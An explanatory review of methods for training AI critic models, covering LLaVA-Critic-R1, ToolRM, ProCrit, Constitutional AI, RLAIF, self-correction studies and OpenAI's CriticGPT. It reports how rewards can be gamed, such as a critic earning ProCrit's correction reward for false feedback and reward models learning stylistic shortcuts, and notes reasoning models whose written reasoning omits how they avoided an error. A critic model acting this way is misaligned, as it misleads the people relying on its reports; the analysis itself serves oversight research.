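The training data consists of about 40,000 pairs of answers to questions about images. People or a GPT model labeled the better answer in each pair, or labeled the pair a tie. The preference reward is 1 if the model's verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The model may declare a tie, but this earns the preference reward only if the label is also a tie. The format reward requires the model to mark off its reasoning and put its verdict in a box.

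Wang and colleagues removed GPT's explanations of its verdicts from the original data so that the model would have to work out its own reasons instead of copying GPT's. They then trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B using GRPO alone.

The model became a better judge, and it also became better at answering questions itself, which it had never practised during this training. Wang and colleagues report the average scores for each kind of test:

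| Tests | Original model | Asked to reason first | Trained on format only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers | 61.3 | 62.0 | 62.6 | 68.1 |
| General image questions | 58.6 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 60.7 |
| Image reasoning | 42.1 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 45.8 |
| Charts | 73.3 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 74.5 |
| Video reasoning | 46.3 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 53.2 |

The headline gain of 5.7 percent is relative to the original score and includes the two judging tests. Answering also improved. The individual scores on the other 22 tests average 53.4 before training and 56.4 after.

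The middle columns help explain the gain. For one, Wang and colleagues only changed the prompt to ask the model to reason before answering. For the other, they trained it with a format weight of 1 and a preference weight of 0. This format training makes the model's reasoning more consistent but doesn't improve how well it perceives images. It accounts for about half of the improvement in image and video reasoning, and most of that half comes from the prompt alone. It adds little to judging and lowers scores on general image questions.

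Wang and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to better visual perception. Choosing between two descriptions of a picture requires checking both against the picture, and many of the worse answers describe things that aren't in it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate better perception from other effects of training on 40,000 pairs.

They also compared training on these pairs with training on 70,000 questions that the model had to answer:

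| Training | Judging | Answering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 53.4 |
| Judging only | 68.1 | 56.4 |
| Answering only | 57.2 | 56.7 |
| Both at once | 64.9 | 55.5 |
| Judging, then answering | 62.9 | 56.5 |
| Answering, then judging | 64.9 | 57.5 |

Training the model to judge answers improved its own answers almost as much as training it to answer did. However, training it only to answer made it a worse judge than the untrained model. The model answered best when it was trained to answer first and judge second. Anagent's Critic is trained in a similar order, but its first stage is SFT, whereas these models used reinforcement learning for both stages.

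SFT improved judging much less than reinforcement learning did. When Wang and colleagues trained the model to reproduce GPT's explanations for the same 40,000 pairs, its judging score rose only from 61.3 to 62.0, compared with 68.1 for reinforcement learning on the labels alone. A model can evidently learn to write evaluations like GPT's without getting much better at reaching the right verdict. Using SFT before reinforcement learning gave averages between 64.5 and 67.5, although one of these versions scored highest on one of the two judging tests.

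In a further test, the trained model answered each question 128 times and then chose among its own answers in a knockout tournament. On five benchmarks, its average score rose from 54.9 for a single answer to 64.0. Choosing the most common answer gave 58.3, and using the original model as the judge gave 59.4. Selection training made the model a much better judge of its own answers. But at least one of the 128 answers was right for 93.9 percent of the questions. Some of these were surely lucky guesses, but the judge still often failed to pick a right answer when there was one.

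### From choosing to writing feedback

Wang and colleagues tested the model on choosing or answering, but didn't test whether the same training would help it write feedback for an actor. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, tested this with ToolRM, a family of models that judge function calls. Function calls are the structured commands a language model uses to operate other software, such as a flight-booking system.

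Li and colleagues collected responses from five models and scored them by how closely their function calls matched a known correct response. In each training pair, the response with the higher score is the right choice. The same model can produce the right choice in one pair and the wrong one in another, so style is a less reliable guide than in Anagent's data. The two responses also appear in random order, so the critic gains nothing by always favoring the first.

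The reward is 1 if a program can extract a choice from the critic's output and that choice is right, and 0 otherwise. Correct format is therefore required for the reward but earns nothing by itself. Li and colleagues first tried training a critic to score single responses, but it learned to imitate the distribution of scores in the training data and did poorly on unfamiliar tasks.

Selection training on 30,000 pairs raised the judging accuracy of one four-billion-parameter model from 57.6 to 71.9 percent. A judgment counts as correct only if the model picks the right response in both orders of presentation. Li and colleagues then had this model write critiques for a second model of the same size, which used them to edit its function calls.

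On 823 tasks, the untrained critic raised the actor's accuracy by 9.4 points over having no critic, and the trained critic raised it by 11.4. Selection training therefore added 2.0 points, or about 16 tasks, and some of that could be chance. This comparison is close to the experiment missing for Anagent's Critic. It suggests that practice at choosing helps a critic write better feedback, but far less than it helps the critic choose. The trained critic's output was also shorter, averaging 1,111 tokens instead of 3,211.

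### Rewarding feedback that leads to a correction

*ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the critic for feedback that works. The actor decides whether a social media post with an image and text is sarcastic. The critic reads the actor's reasoning, writes feedback and gives the reasoning a score, $s$, of 0, 1 or 2. The actor then answers again from scratch, using the feedback. Both start as copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the critic is no larger than the actor, but a stronger model wrote the critic's SFT examples.

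After SFT, Xu and colleagues train the critic using GRPO with the sum of three rewards:

$$r_{\text{critic}} = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{align}} + r_{\text{act}}$$

$$r_{\text{align}} = \begin{cases} s-1 & \text{if the draft's answer is right} \\ 1-s & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases} \qquad r_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if a wrong answer becomes right} \\ -1 & \text{if a right answer becomes wrong} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

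The format reward, $r_{\text{fmt}}$, is 1 if the output contains properly marked feedback and a valid score. The alignment reward, $r_{\text{align}}$, favors high scores for right answers and low scores for wrong ones. To compute the last term, $r_{\text{act}}$, Xu and colleagues send the feedback to a frozen copy of the actor and compare its new answer with the known label. The totals for well-formatted output include these:

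| Draft | Critic's score | Answer after feedback | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | 0 | Still wrong | 2 |
| Wrong | 2 | Still wrong | 0 |
| Right | 2 | Still right | 2 |
| Right | 0 | Wrong | −1 |

For a right answer, the best that feedback can do is leave it alone. This discourages false alarms.

Xu and colleagues intend the alignment reward to improve the calibration of the critic's scores, but it discourages the critic from expressing doubt. If the critic thinks the draft is right with probability $p$, a score of 2 earns $2p-1$ on average, a score of 0 earns $1-2p$, and a score of 1 always earns 0. Unless $p$ is one half, either 0 or 2 has the highest expected reward. Under the critic's prompt, a score of 1 is for partly sound reasoning, and a right answer doesn't guarantee a high score. The reward instead trains the critic to give a 2 when it thinks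 the answer is probably right and a 0 when it thinks the answer is probably wrong.

Xu and colleagues also use the scores as one part of the actor's reward when they train it afterwards. Without this part, the actor's first drafts scored 79.9 instead of 81.1 on MMSD2.0, one of their two main benchmarks.

These are the F1 scores for identifying sarcastic posts, with different kinds of revision and with parts of the critic's reward removed:

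| Setting | MMSD2.0 | MMSD |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 81.1 | 78.4 |
| Revision without feedback | 75.9 | 77.1 |
| Critic trained with SFT only | 81.5 | 79.4 |
| Critic with all three rewards | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| Without the format reward | 82.4 | 80.1 |
| Without the alignment reward | 82.2 | 79.6 |
| Without the correction reward | 82.6 | 79.4 |

A second attempt without feedback made the actor worse, so rewriting alone can't explain the gain. Reinforcement learning also improved on the SFT critic, by 1.6 and 1.3 points. But this comparison favors the later critic, because Xu and colleagues use the same final actor for every kind of revision, and that actor had trained on feedback from the critic with all three rewards.

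The last row is the most relevant to Anagent. Without the correction reward, the critic is trained only on format and a correct verdict. It scores 1.1 points higher than the SFT critic on one benchmark and no higher on the other. Adding the correction reward raises the scores by another 0.5 points on the first and 1.3 on the second. This pattern fits Li and colleagues' result that training on verdicts is of uncertain help to written feedback. But each benchmark has only about 2,400 test posts, so half a point is roughly a dozen posts, and these results don't show which of the three rewards matters most.

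The gains also didn't carry over to a third benchmark, made from Reddit posts instead of the Twitter posts used in training. Revision lowered the F1 score there from 84.8 to 83.7 and accuracy from 87.2 to 85.7 percent. After feedback, the actor found more of the sarcastic posts but also mislabeled more of the sincere ones as sarcastic. The critic had learned when to leave right answers alone on Twitter posts, but this did not fully transfer to Reddit posts.

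### What goes unscored

Anagent's selection training doesn't check the grades or advice that the Critic gives when the system is in use. It also doesn't check the Critic's reasons for its choice. In the example about Systems A and B, the Critic would earn the full reward for choosing critique 1 even if it had misread the table and thought the right figure was 58.4. LLaVA-Critic-R1 and ToolRM have the same gap.

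ProCrit's correction reward measures whether feedback was useful, but not whether it was true. Suppose a photo shows a traffic jam in heavy rain, and the actor labels its caption, "what a perfect day", as sincere. The critic describes the photo as a funeral, and the actor changes its answer to sarcastic. The critic earns the full point for a correction, although its description is false. It would have earned nothing for feedback that accurately described the traffic jam but didn't change the actor's answer.

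This is a particular weakness of yes-or-no tasks. Telling the actor that its answer is wrong reveals the right one, so the explanation needn't contribute anything. In a task like Anagent's, a bare verdict doesn't show the actor what to change, so the critique's text would have to help more to earn a reward for successful corrections.

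## Self-critique and AI feedback without a stronger critic

Anagent's Critic learned from another company's model, and ProCrit's rewards depended on known labels. Developers of the most capable models have no stronger critic to copy, and many of their tasks have no answer key. One alternative is to let a model critique its own work.

### Helping people find flaws

Saunders and colleagues tried this with summaries that cover one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. People first wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries, and a model learned from them. People then critiqued that model's summaries, and a new model learned to write both summaries and critiques. In later rounds, people also judged whether critiques were helpful and rewrote summaries to address them. The final model learned all these tasks together through SFT, so the actor and the critic were the same network.

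Saunders and colleagues then asked people to list every flaw they could find in summaries of long passages. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model. Those who saw the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78 percent of the model's own summaries, compared with 54 percent for people working alone.

The extra flaws might have been plausible mistakes by the model that people accepted too easily. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had some writers plant a subtle flaw in a summary and later look for it in other people's critiques. People found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with help and 27 percent without. The writers considered 71 percent of the critiques valid with help and 73 percent without, so the help added roughly two valid critiques for every invalid one. The task isn't very hard for people, though, so the result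 may not carry over to work they struggle to check.

The critiques were less clearly useful to the model itself. Revising with a critique beat revising without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Writing eight direct revisions and keeping the one the model rated best may have worked even better. Small models hardly improved with either method.

People probably gained more because they had been told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so a critique could point them to something they hadn't read. The model was given the whole passage both times.

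### Flaws the model detects but doesn't describe

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether the model could tell that a summary was flawed without being able to explain the flaw. They had it write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. One was to keep the summary that the model thought less likely to contain a flaw. The other was to have the model critique both, ask a person how serious each valid critique was, and keep the summary with the less serious one. If $q$ is the average quality of the summaries kept, the gap is

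$$\text{gap} = q_{\text{detection}} - q_{\text{critique}}.$$

A positive gap suggests that the model has information about flaws that its critiques leave out. For summaries, the gap was positive and about the same for models of every size. It was also positive for a logic puzzle, but negative for addition and for reading comprehension questions, where choosing by critique worked better.

The gap in summaries may have a less interesting explanation. The model might recognize a writer's style and have learned that this writer's summaries tend to have flaws, which would give it nothing useful to write in a critique. Anagent's Critic could take the same kind of shortcut with Gemini's style.

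OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, learned from people's choices between critiques.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used self-critique in *Constitutional AI* to train an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles describing the behavior they wanted and started with a model trained only to be helpful, which often complied with harmful requests.

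1. The model answers a request meant to provoke a harmful response. In one example, someone wants to get into a neighbor's Wi-Fi, and the model recommends an app.
2. The model critiques its answer using a principle chosen at random. Here it writes that this would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer. It repeats the second and third steps until it has written four revisions.
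4. Bai and colleagues fine-tune a new model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.
5. The new model writes two answers to each request. A separate feedback model reads both, along with a principle, and chooses the less harmful one.
6. Bai and colleagues train a preference model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness. Its scores are the reward for reinforcement learning.

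Only the second step uses a written critique. In the fifth, the feedback model chooses between two answers, and Bai and colleagues record the choice as a probability. If the feedback model gives one answer a 70 percent chance of being better, the preference model learns to predict 70 percent instead of 100 percent. In one version, the feedback model reasons in writing before it chooses, but the actor never receives this reasoning.

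The critiques never become training data for a critic, because the new model is trained only on the revisions. Bai and colleagues also use the revisions from every round, without filtering out those that are no better than the answers they replaced.

People who compared the models found the final models less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm. But too much reinforcement learning made the final models preachy, and they began adding the same reassuring phrases to most answers to harmful requests.

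Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were necessary. They had models revise their answers with and without writing a critique first, then scored the revisions using a preference model trained on human judgments of harm. Critiques helped small models but made almost no difference for large ones. The researchers read critiques by their largest model and found many of them inaccurate or exaggerated, although the revisions were usually less harmful than the original answers. They kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

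One likely reason is that the revision instruction already includes removing anything harmful. A capable model can recognize advice on breaking into a Wi-Fi network without a critique. An instruction to correct any errors in the comparison of Systems A and B would help much less, because the model would still have to find the wrong figure.

This result also points to a weakness in revision filters, which would have kept many of the inaccurate critiques because the revisions that followed them were better.

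### AI labels compared with human labels

The second stage of Constitutional AI became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared it directly with training on human labels. They trained small Google models on three tasks and had people judge the results:

| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 71% | 73% |
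| Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies judged harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The first two differences are small enough to be due to chance. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

The model that supplied these labels was much larger than the one being trained. But when Lee and colleagues used a labeler of the same size for summaries, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the SFT model's 68 percent of the time. They also had a model score each reply directly during training. For helpful dialogue, the scorer was an exact copy of the model before training, and people preferred the trained model's replies 66 percent of the time. A model can therefore improve using its own judgments, at least when the goal is a reply that people like.

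The labels could still carry the labeler's biases into the trained model. Lee and colleagues found that the order of the two answers affected which one the labeler chose, especially with small labelers, so they had it compare each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Labelers may also favor text like their own, and swapping the order doesn't correct that. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats AI labels as a proxy for human preferences and examines how errors in the proxy affect what the model learns.

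### Does self-correction work?

RLAIF needs a model to compare answers, while self-correction needs it to find a particular mistake and fix it. *Self-Refine* reported large gains from doing this with prompts alone. These are some of its scores before and after revision:

| Task | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | GPT-4 before | GPT-4 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in a conversation | 36.4 | 63.6 | 25.4 | 74.6 |
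| Text using a list of concepts | 28.0 | 37.0 | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | 14.8 | 23.0 | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Math word problems | 64.1 | 64.1 | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The conversation scores show how often a judge preferred each version, so they measure taste more than correctness. The method barely improved the math scores, which do measure correctness. ChatGPT's feedback on 94 percent of the math answers was that everything looked good. Revision helped more when an outside source identified the wrong answers, raising GPT-3.5's score from 64.1 to 68.9.

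Specific feedback also worked better than generic feedback. On making code faster, ChatGPT scored 27.5 with specific feedback, 26.0 with generic feedback and 24.8 when it revised without any. Bad critiques caused most of the 35 code and math failures that were analyzed. The critique suggested the wrong fix in 61 percent of the failures and put the error in the wrong place in 33 percent. In the other 6 percent, the model failed to carry out good feedback.

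Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that self-correction often makes reasoning worse. They had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. In one setting, the models had no outside help. In the other, a known right answer determined when to stop, so a model revised only if its answer was wrong. These are the percentages of correct answers on grade-school math problems and multiple-choice questions about common sense:

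| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds without help | Revising only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, math | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, math | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The last column is weak evidence of whether the models can find their own mistakes. Stopping at every right answer sets $p_{cc}$, the chance that a correct answer stays correct, to 1, so accuracy can't fall. Being told that an answer is wrong also rules out one option. The common-sense questions have five options, and GPT-3.5 first got 24.2 percent of them wrong. If it had guessed among the remaining options, it would have corrected about a quarter of these answers on the first retry and a third of the rest on the second. Its score would have risen to 87.9 percent, close to the 89.7 percent it achieved with self-correction.

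Without this help, the models changed too many right answers. Llama-2's accuracy on the math problems fell from 62.0 percent to 36.5 with one prompt and 41.5 with another. GPT-4-Turbo, the newest model tested, fell only from 91.5 to 90.0 or 91.0, depending on the prompt. It answered 200 questions, so the drop is one to three questions and could easily be chance. These models are now old, so the numbers are better evidence of why self-correction fails than of how often it fails today.

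Huang and colleagues objected to the use of right answers in other systems, but *Self-Refine*'s main results didn't use them. They criticized *Self-Refine* for its prompts on a task that required writing text with a list of concepts. The original prompt didn't clearly ask for every concept, but the feedback prompt had the model look for missing ones. With these prompts, they found that revision raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. When they asked for all the concepts at the start, the first draft covered 81.8 percent, and revision lowered that to 75.1 percent.

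This is a strong objection to that result, but it doesn't account for the gains in conversation or code. Huang and colleagues accept that self-correction can improve style and safety, where models are better at judging their own answers. On math, the two papers mostly agree. *Self-Refine*'s critic approved nearly everything, so the scores barely changed. Huang and colleagues' prompts told the model to look for problems, which gave it more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

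They also disagree about whether critiques are a good use of computing time. *Self-Refine* found that people preferred its revised outputs to four separate attempts by the same model. But Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to math problems. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0 percent, while taking the most common of nine separate answers scored 88.2 percent. When answers are easy to compare, voting may be a better use of computing time than criticism.

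### Self-correction in reasoning models

Newer models often reason at length before answering, and may check their work along the way. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in this reasoning to see whether the models would recover. On grade-school math problems, models from the R1 family reached the right answer while leaving the error in place in 55 to 78 percent of cases, and openly corrected it in less than 6 percent. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error much more often, in 42.7 percent of cases on these problems and 81.9 percent on a harder set.

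The R1 models must have had some way to avoid the error's effect, but their written reasoning didn't show it. This resembles the gap Saunders and colleagues measured between detecting a flaw and describing it. A user would get the right answer, but another model reading the reasoning for advice would still encounter the mistake.

Models may also recover from a planted error more easily than they find their own. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. It reports that two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and a version of Claude, corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. It proposes that stronger models make deeper errors, which is plausible because they already avoid the easy mistakes.

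A higher correction rate doesn't mean a larger benefit from criticism or a better final score. Suppose a weak model gets 40 of 100 answers wrong and corrects a quarter of them, while a strong model gets 10 wrong and corrects one. If neither changes a right answer to a wrong one, the weak model finishes with 70 right answers and the strong model with 91.

Changing how a model organizes its reasoning can also help. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) has the model write its reasoning as separate steps, find the first wrong one and start again from the step before it. This method, Thought-ICS, improved accuracy overall without access to the correct answers, whereas some existing methods lowered it. Locating the error lets the model keep the earlier steps instead of rewriting everything, which limits the damage a bad revision can do.

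*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) keeps Huang and colleagues' distinction between correction with and without outside feedback. Improvement after outside feedback doesn't show that a model could have found the mistake alone.

### Training models on their own critiques

Several systems train models to critique or correct themselves instead of relying on prompts. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) cites SCoRe, an earlier system that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct its answers over several turns. Such systems can work without a stronger critic, but they still need some evidence of which answers are good.

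For Critic-RM, that evidence comes from people. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, trained a reward model to write a critique of a response before scoring it. They began with pairs of responses in which people had marked the better one. A language model wrote several critiques of each response, with a score from 1 to 10 attached to each. Yu, Chen and colleagues kept a pair only if the average score for the preferred response, $\bar{s}(y^+)$, was higher than the average for the other:

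$$\bar{s}(y^+) > \bar{s}(y^-)$$

This filter tests whether the critic's verdict is right, whereas a revision filter tests whether its advice helps. Suppose the preferred response gets scores of 8, 7 and 3, and the other gets 5, 6 and 4. The averages are 6 and 5, so the pair passes, even though one critique gave the preferred response only 3. To reduce this problem, Yu, Chen and colleagues had the same model either combine the critiques into a summary or rank them and keep the best. A critique that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason can still survive.

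The reward model first learned to write the remaining critiques, then gradually shifted to predicting people's preferences. It was 3.7 to 7.3 percent more accurate than standard reward models and judge models at choosing the better response. Although the critiques had been chosen for their verdicts, they also helped models correct faulty reasoning, raising accuracy by 2.5 to 3.2 percent. As with ToolRM, this gain was smaller than the gain in choosing responses.

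In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used critiques to train the actor instead. They first trained two Qwen models on 4,000 math problems with ordinary GRPO. A program gave each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the known one and 0 otherwise. GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every attempt fails, and after training the weaker model still failed all four attempts on about 29 percent of the problems, and the stronger one on 3.75 percent.

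The models could solve some of these problems after reading a critique by GPT-4o, a more capable model. Telling them only that their answer was wrong also sometimes helped. Critique-GRPO therefore trains the model on both its first answers and the revisions it writes after a critique. It gives more weight to correct revisions that the model was unlikely to write without help. The model can learn from a correct revision even when all its first answers are wrong.

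Qwen2.5-7B scored about 4.4 points higher on average across eight tests of math, science and general reasoning than it did with other training methods, and Qwen3-8B scored about 3.8 points higher. In a separate experiment, the model critiqued its own answers during training and then solved 66.7 percent of the problems on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 50.0 percent after ordinary GRPO. That is a difference of five problems out of 30. The result suggests that self-critique can help during training, but the critic didn't have to be reliable on its own, because the training also had known answers to check against.

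*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) combines the actor and critic in a single output. The model writes a solution step, critiques and scores it, then writes the next. It first learns this pattern through SFT on synthetic examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards good reasoning, consistent critiques and correct format.

Critiquing each step could catch a mistake before the model builds on it. But an answer key can directly confirm only the final result, and the R1 models often got the right answer despite an error in their reasoning. If the reward for critiques depended only on the final answer, a model could earn it while approving a wrong step, or lose it despite correctly rejecting one. To train critiques of individual steps reliably, developers would need a way to check each step.

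## CriticGPT: people choose the better critique

It is hard to check a critic when nobody knows what is wrong with the work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI therefore paid people to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to compare critiques of that code. The researchers used these comparisons to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 and the successor to OpenAI's 2022 critics.

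CriticGPT quotes passages from an answer and comments on each. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The function only checked that a file's path began with "/safedir", so a file in "/safedir-old" would also pass. CriticGPT pointed this out, and also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the request didn't mention writing.

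### Putting bugs in on purpose

The contractors came from the pool that trained ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience with Python. Most of the training data came from this procedure:

1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule.
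3. The contractor compares four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth is the contractor's own description of the bug.
4. The contractor rates each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it names the bug, whether it misses other serious problems, whether it contains nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it is overall.

Contractors can compare critiques much more easily when they already know of one bug in the code. Otherwise they have to verify every claim and also notice any problems that all the critiques miss. Contractors agreed with one another most about whether a critique named the inserted bug. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but less often when they knew of a bug. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics on unaltered code alone. These critics did much worse on both inserted and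 natural bugs, according to GPT-4, which stood in for the human raters in this test.

CriticGPT's training followed the older two-stage method that DPO shortens. A reward model first learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings, and proximal policy optimization then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly. CriticGPT therefore writes critiques during training, unlike Anagent's Critic.

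The inserted bug affects the reward only through the rankings, so the reward model could learn a shortcut like the one in Anagent's data. Contractors tended to rate their own descriptions more highly than independent raters did. These descriptions also averaged 126 tokens, compared with 310 for the models' critiques. Three of the six pairs in each comparison include the contractor's description, so a reward model could get many of those right by recognizing how contractors write. The shortcut wouldn't help with the other three pairs, where models wrote both critiques.

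### People, models and the two together

McAleese and colleagues tested the critics on inserted bugs that they had kept out of training, and on natural bugs from answers that a contractor had given a low score during ChatGPT's ordinary training. Natural bugs are more realistic but easier for people to find, since a person had already caught each one.

Contractors also wrote critiques of their own. They could run the code and look things up, and they took about 50 minutes per task. Other contractors then compared critiques without knowing who had written them.

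On inserted bugs, they preferred the models' critiques to people's more than 80 percent of the time. Both CriticGPT and ChatGPT, which was prompted to write critiques but not trained to, caught far more of the bugs than people did. This is more impressive because contractors had tried to insert bugs that a model would sometimes miss, and nobody had checked whether people would miss them. McAleese and colleagues think people caught fewer mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. Some also didn't know the Python libraries involved. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to match CriticGPT at catching inserted bugs.

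The preferences were weaker for natural bugs:

| Comparison | First critique preferred |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT or a person alone | 62.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT or a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7% |

The paper's margins of error are narrow because they are for 69 percent confidence, but all three results stay above 50 percent if the margins are doubled. In its announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI described the second result as showing that people with CriticGPT "outperform" those without it 60 percent of the time, but the experiment measured how often another contractor preferred their critique.

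Contractors who worked with CriticGPT started from its critique and edited it. The edited critiques covered far more of the serious problems than critiques contractors wrote alone, but no more than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than those contractors wrote alone. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and seldom added any, so they mainly helped by filtering out bad ones.

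CriticGPT also reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless. Most of these weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person checked the answer using the critique, and in 24 percent of cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave ratings that low to only 6 percent of the answers first rated flawless. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some of the lower ratings may also have been mistakes, since OpenAI acknowledges that invented problems sometimes mislead its raters.

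In an experiment with an outside measure of correctness, critiques from an early version of the critic didn't significantly improve contractors' choices between two solutions to a programming competition problem. One solution passed the tests and the other failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose and couldn't run the code. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critiques didn't help because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce solutions this hard to tell apart, while the critic had only one attempt at critiquing each.

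They also revisited the gap that Saunders and colleagues had found between detecting a flaw and describing it. They trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, then looked at the 10 percent of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics still named the inserted bug in about 54 percent of these cases, so their critiques contained information that the classifier lacked. But a critic can list several suspicions and be right about one, while a classifier gives only one answer.

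### The price of a longer critique

The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to include the real bug, and also the more likely it is to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues control this balance with a search over possible critiques. Each critique $c$ gets a total score

$$S(c) = r(c) + b\,n(c),$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward model's score, $n(c)$ is the number of passages the critique highlights, and $b$ is a bonus for each one.

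The search makes the critic write four different critiques, each quoting a passage and commenting on it. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest and makes the critic extend each in four ways with another quoted passage and comment. Four rounds produce $4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28$ critiques, and the search returns the one with the highest total.

Suppose three of the critiques of the "/safedir" function are as follows. The scores are invented.

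| Critique | Passages | $r$ | Total, $b = 0.1$ | Total, $b = 0.25$ | Total, $b = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the path bug only | 1 | 2.0 | **2.10** | 2.25 | 2.40 |
| B: the path bug, another real problem and a nitpick | 3 | 1.6 | 1.90 | **2.35** | 2.80 |
| C: everything in B, two more nitpicks and an invented bug | 6 | 0.7 | 1.30 | 2.20 | **3.10** |

B has two more passages than A and 0.4 points less reward, or 0.2 less per added passage, so B scores higher than A once the bonus is above 0.2 per passage. Going from B to C lowers the reward by 0.3 per added passage, so C scores highest once the bonus is above 0.3. The bonus is the same for a real bug and an invented one, so if the reward model can't distinguish them, a larger bonus leads to more of both.

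McAleese and colleagues tried four bonus sizes, which produced critiques averaging two to five highlighted passages. Larger bonuses made critiques more comprehensive but added more spurious claims. The main results above use the setting that averaged four. The researchers don't know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would require collecting separate human ratings for each.

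Without the search, CriticGPT was sometimes less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural bugs, partly because it had learned to leave out kinds of errors that contractors rarely inserted.

Current models still face this trade-off. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a GPT-5.6 model review programs by Claude Haiku 4.5 that passed the visible tests. Some of these programs failed other tests, which were hidden from the reviewer. A single reading caught 10.7 percent of the faulty programs. Across eight readings, 30.0 percent of the faulty programs were caught at least once, but 16.0 percent of the correct programs also drew at least one objection. Pooling 20 readings from three reviewers raised these figures to 48.2 and 36.0 percent. Unclear instructions may explain many of the misses. Two model raters judged that, for 44 of 57 faulty programs that no reading caught,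 the instructions didn't settle what the hidden tests expected.

### What an inserted bug can stand in for

CriticGPT's critiques go to a person, and no actor revises the code, so McAleese and colleagues don't test whether applying a critique improves the code. They also don't test the effect on ChatGPT. They thought the ideal experiment would train one version of ChatGPT on ratings made with CriticGPT and another on ratings made without it, then compare the code they write. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training data.

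The CriticGPT paper doesn't test whether critiques lead to better revisions, but inserting bugs partly makes up for this. The contractor who inserted a bug knows which edit made the code worse, so a critique that identifies that edit points to something worth fixing. This is better evidence that a critique is useful than its similarity to a reference text. It is also better evidence than preference alone, since people can prefer a critique that doesn't lead to a better revision.

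But finding the bug doesn't guarantee a correct fix. The critique may also describe a bug that doesn't exist, and an actor that tries to fix that one could break working code. Contractors rate critiques for invented problems, but they rely on judgment, while running the revised code would show the damage. McAleese and colleagues could have asked ChatGPT to revise some of the altered programs using each critique, then checked whether the inserted bug was gone and the rest still worked.

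Dong did measure revisions. Adding one sentence to the reviewer's instructions, telling it to look for what the visible tests don't cover, increased the number of faulty programs it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. In the comparison that isolates the sentence's effect, the share of programs passing the hidden tests after one revision rose by 5.4 points, with a margin of error from −0.9 to 12.1. The revised code may therefore have been no better, even though the reviewer flagged many more faults.

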